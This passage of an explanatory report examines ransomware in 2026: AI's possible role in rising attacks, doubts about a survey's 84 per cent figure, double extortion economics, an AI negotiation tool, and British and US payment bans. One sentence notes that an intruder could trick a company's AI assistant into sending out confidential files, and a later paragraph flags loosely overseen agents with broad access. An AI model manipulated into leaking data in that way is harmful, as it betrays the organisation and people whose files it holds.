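### Whether AI has affected the totals

The number of victims has clearly risen, unlike the share who pay or the average payment. Check Point Research counted 2,830 victims on leak sites in the third quarter of 2026, the most on record, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026) suggests AI as a possible explanation. It also reports that Comparitech counted 2,627 attacks, though the organisations concerned had confirmed only 247 of them.

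The rise in ransomware attacks may have causes other than AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026) cites Nord Security's view that the market is recovering from police operations, and that crews can attack more victims because they increasingly skip encryption. Check Point Research found 42 groups that had never listed a victim before. New groups like these could come from beginners using AI agents or from experienced criminals leaving their old crews. The Gentlemen, one of the two most active groups, seems to have started the second way, after a former Qilin affiliate fell out with Qilin over money.

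The average price of access to a victim's network has also dropped, from $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026. Darkweb IQ, which supplied these figures to Chainalysis, attributes the fall partly to AI-assisted tools and partly to a glut of stolen login data.

Fewer victims are paying, although we would expect more to pay if AI made threats more persuasive. The unusually large payments of spring 2026 came mostly from law firms threatened by the Silent Ransom Group, whose members phone lawyers while posing as IT support and sometimes walk into their offices. AI could still be having an effect, since payments might have fallen further without it. Most of the AI-run attacks described above also happened after 2025, the last year for which Chainalysis has a total.

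### The claim that AI played a part in 84 per cent of attacks

In October 2026, Semperis gave a much higher estimate of AI's role. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) reports that the company surveyed 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries. All worked at organisations that had suffered a successful ransomware attack, so the survey can't show how common AI is in attacks that fail.

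The 84 per cent is the sum of the 40 per cent of respondents who reported an AI-based attack and the 44 per cent who said that attackers had exploited their organisation's own AI systems. Only the first figure is about criminals' own use of AI. An intruder might trick a company's AI assistant into sending out confidential files without using any AI of their own. Chris Inglis, a former US National Cyber Director and a Semperis board member, told CBS News that intruders have always used whatever tools they find in a network.

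Respondents had little evidence for that figure, since even Bitdefender's investigators could not tell how much a model had done in the 3AM attack. Respondents could better judge whether someone had misused their own AI systems, because they could check the logs.

The French results are another reason for doubt. Clubic's *En France, 1 attaque par ransomware sur 5 aurait exploité les systèmes* (2026) reports that attackers used AI in only 1 per cent of French cases. Ransomware crews work across borders and have no obvious reason to avoid AI in France, so the gap between 1 and 40 per cent probably reflects what respondents believed or how they understood the question.

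Semperis sells protection and recovery for identity systems, which manage a company's accounts and logins. Its survey also found that 87 per cent of attacks targeted these systems and only half of the victims had dedicated backups of them. Proofpoint, which sells email security, found that 65 per cent of victims thought AI had made the attack more effective, mainly through better phishing emails (Infosecurity Magazine, *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*, 2026). Securin (2026) analysed 7,061 victims from 2025 and concluded that AI was critical to only a small number of campaigns. Securin sells AI-based security testing, so it had no obvious reason to understate AI's role.

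Semperis's figures on threats to staff are more credible, because people know when they have received a threatening letter. Fifty-seven per cent of respondents reported threatening texts, letters or packages, and 19 per cent reported physical intrusions by attackers. Help Net Security's *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families* (2026) adds that attackers threatened employees' relatives or friends at 37 per cent of the organisations. At 23 per cent, someone made a false emergency call to send police to a person's location, and at a quarter, employees or relatives needed medical or psychological treatment. CBS News reports that employees or relatives at 14 per cent had to change jobs, offices or homes. The survey doesn't show whether AI helped the attackers choose or find these people.

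### Why backups don't stop a threat to publish

A victim of double extortion faces two threats, and the most it should pay is the sum of what each is worth. For the payroll company, the limit for the threat to publish was £1 million. Suppose encryption would cost it another £1 million, with p at 1 and q at 0.1. The combined limit is

(1 − 0.1) × £1 million + £1 million = £1.9 million

A good backup removes the £900,000 for encryption but leaves the £1 million for publication.

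In Sophos's survey, two thirds of organisations with encrypted data recovered it from backups, but 48 per cent paid the ransom, so at least 14 per cent did both. The survey doesn't show how many of these paid to prevent publication of their data.

Victims have nevertheless become less willing to pay for silence. Coveware reports that the share of victims who paid after theft without encryption fell to 15 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Its *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that nearly 25 per cent paid in the CL0P gang's first mass data extortion campaign, in 2021. At the time, victims knew less about what attackers had taken and often hoped that paying would end the matter.

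Paying a ransom has often failed to protect victims from further extortion or exposure. Police found in 2024 that LockBit had kept the data of victims who paid to have it deleted. The software company Klue reportedly paid a group called Icarus in 2026, but a second group already had samples of the data. The Gentlemen took a ransom from MIP Holdings, a South African technology company, and later began to extort the company's clients. James Finlay of Coveware told ASCII.jp about a victim who had paid eight times. In the third quarter of 2026, leaked chats of the Silent Ransom Group identified several victims that had paid to keep the attacks on them secret.

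The payroll company could weaken the threat by disclosing the theft to its clients, as Coveware recommends. Paying rarely removes the legal duty to notify them anyway. But disclosure can't recover the employees' stolen bank details, and Coveware expects some groups to return to encrypting data if victims stop paying to keep stolen data private.

### AI for the victim's negotiator

Surefire Cyber, a company that negotiates for victims, built an AI tool from 15,000 messages in nearly 1,000 past negotiations. The messages don't include names, but the company linked them to each negotiation's original demand, final payment and length. The tool advises negotiators on the tone, timing and wording of their replies, according to a Bloomberg story carried by ot.gr.

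Joe Tarraf used it after Qilin attacked a Montreal retailer that would run out of cash within a month. He posed as an IT employee, obtained a list of the stolen files and got the attackers to prove that they could decrypt data. This test would have revealed a lost key like JadePuffer's. He also told Qilin that the retailer had made no profit for two years and invited them to check this in the stolen accounts. The GTG-2002 operator had used such accounts to set a higher ransom, but here they supported the victim's claim that it had little money. The retailer paid $175,000.

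Surefire's clients who paid between January and September 2026 paid 15 per cent less on average than those who paid in the same months of 2025. The company says factors other than AI may have contributed. Sophos found that the median ransom demand had fallen 65 per cent in two years, so some decline was likely even without the AI tool. Surefire also credits the tool with cutting the time to a settlement by 30 per cent. A faster settlement helps a retailer about to run out of cash, but other victims may prefer slow talks while investigators work out what the attackers took. Criminals can get similar advice, as the Russian hackers did in the Israeli case.

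### Britain's plan in December 2026

The British government wants to ban ransom payments by operators of critical infrastructure and by public bodies such as hospitals, schools and councils. Goodwin's *The UK’s Ransomware Strategy* (2026) describes the plan as it stood in February, when it also included a regime to prevent payments by others and a duty to report attacks. Under the version the government published in July 2025, a private company would have had to notify officials before paying. The officials could then have offered advice or warned the company that the payment might be illegal, for example because the recipients were under sanctions.

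On 3 December 2026, Security Minister Dan Jarvis confirmed the ban but dropped the duty to notify officials before paying, according to *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026). Medium and large organisations would have to report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it and again after 28 days, and disclose any payment after making it. The ban was not yet law. The government planned to include the measures in a National Cyber Action Plan the following week and to legislate through a forthcoming National Security Bill.

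The payroll company is private, so it could still pay. With ninety employees, it would count as medium-sized by the usual British definition and would have to report the attack. But a criminal who sets a 48-hour deadline, as the GTG-2002 operator sometimes did, could have the money before the first report was due.

Jarvis told Parliament that the government still lacked a comprehensive picture of ransomware incidents, which the reports should help to provide. The government will encourage small businesses to report but not require it, according to LBC's *Schools, hospitals and councils banned from paying ransom to hackers*. If cheap AI agents make small victims worth extorting, official figures may therefore be slow to reflect the change.

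### The case for a ban and the objections

Supporters of a ban argue that criminals will stop attacking organisations that cannot pay. A ban could change behaviour in local government. In Sophos's survey, 72 per cent of state and local government bodies whose data was encrypted paid the ransom, a higher share than in any other sector. A ban would also let a council truthfully tell attackers that it is not allowed to pay.

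A ban's effect depends on how much an attack costs. If a ban cut the chance that a council pays from 20 to 1 per cent, and the usual ransom were $100,000, the average income per break-in would fall from $20,000 to $1,000. A crew that spends $5,000 worth of labour on each break-in would choose other targets. But the retailers' attacker spent only about $440 to $670 on AI for each compromised company, so an attack of that kind could still be worthwhile. An attacker who scans the whole internet may also not notice that the ban covers a victim until after the theft.

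Refusing to pay can also harm other people. The state of Berlin turned down Rhysida's demand for 30 bitcoin in 2026, and the group published more than five terabytes of data, including citizens' personal information. Mondaq warns that a payment ban could prolong the disruption of essential services, and that whether it would deter attacks is untested. For a hospital without a usable backup, a long outage could endanger patients. A ban would cause this harm only if paying would have restored the systems sooner, which attackers can't guarantee.

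A hospital might also pay secretly through a supplier or consultant. It would then have to trust criminals who could threaten to reveal the illegal payment. The Silent Ransom Group leak shows that such secrets can come out even without a threat. Strict penalties would discourage secret payments, but they would also give victims who paid anyway a stronger reason to hide it.

The law firm Slaughter and May expects that attackers may turn to private firms outside the ban, which could include the hospitals' own suppliers. In 2024 Qilin attacked a company that runs medical tests for British hospitals and demanded $50 million. The government could extend the ban to some suppliers, but attackers can also shift their pressure to individuals. Arete told Chainalysis that some groups had responded to falling payments by contacting victims' employees and customers, and that others had searched stolen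 data for material to make their threats more specific. AI reduces the work needed to search the data.

### North Carolina and Florida

Two American states had narrower bans before Britain's, which the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) calls the first of its kind. North Carolina's law, passed in 2021, forbids state agencies and local governments to pay attackers who encrypt data and offer to decrypt it for a ransom. It also forbids them to communicate with such attackers, so they could not stall them or ask for a list of stolen files as Tarraf did. Florida's law, passed in 2022, bars state agencies, counties and municipalities from paying but doesn't forbid them to communicate with attackers. It also covers ransoms to prevent the publication of data, whereas North Carolina's wording refers to encryption.

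DCOD claims that bans in North Carolina and Britain have led more victims to openly refuse to pay, but it offers no measurements, and Britain's wider ban was not in force when the claim was published. Payment rates have also fallen among victims that no ban covers. To isolate the effect of the American laws, researchers would have to compare how attacks and payments changed after the laws took effect with how they changed in similar states without a ban. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

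### Measures against the earlier stages

The table combines recommendations for stopping a campaign before the ransom demand arrives. They come from Coveware, Sophos and Help Net Security's report on the Semperis survey.

| Stage | Measures |
|---|---|
| Initial access | Expose fewer systems to the internet, install fixes, use login methods that resist phishing, and check callers' identities before resetting passwords |
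| Lateral movement | Limit suppliers' accounts, and investigate network scans and unexpected remote-access tools |
| Exfiltration | Watch for unusual transfers to cloud storage and file-sharing services |
| Encryption | Keep protected backups, including of the identity system, and decide beforehand who may shut machines down |
| Demand | Prepare to inform clients, protect staff and their families, and involve the police |

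Coveware saw lateral movement and exfiltration in 76 per cent of its cases in the second quarter of 2026. Both steps give defenders a chance to interrupt an attack, but this activity is hard to spot because attackers often use the same remote-access and file-transfer tools as the victim's staff.

Stolen logins are a bigger problem than new exploits, at least for now. IT-Online's *Compromised identities fuel to the fire that is ransomware* (2026) reports Sophos's finding that 79 per cent of attacks began with a compromised identity. In 97 per cent of the cases caused by stolen credentials, the victim had multi-factor authentication somewhere, so the attackers probably found accounts it didn't protect or a way around it. Sophos ran the survey in early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It expects open models to give attackers a growing advantage in exploiting vulnerabilities.

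Companies also create openings for attackers with their own AI agents. According to DLA Piper (2026), the incident response firm S-RM considers agents with broad access and little oversight a more pressing risk than fully autonomous attacks. An agent that can read every mailbox could do much of an extortionist's searching, so limiting its access protects against threats to publish stolen data as well as against break-ins.

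Smaller organisations find it harder to stop attacks early. In Sophos's survey, 34 per cent of those with 100 to 250 employees stopped the attack before encryption or extortion, compared with 46 per cent of those with 3,001 to 5,000. The survey included no organisations with fewer than 100 employees, so the results don't cover firms as small as the payroll company.
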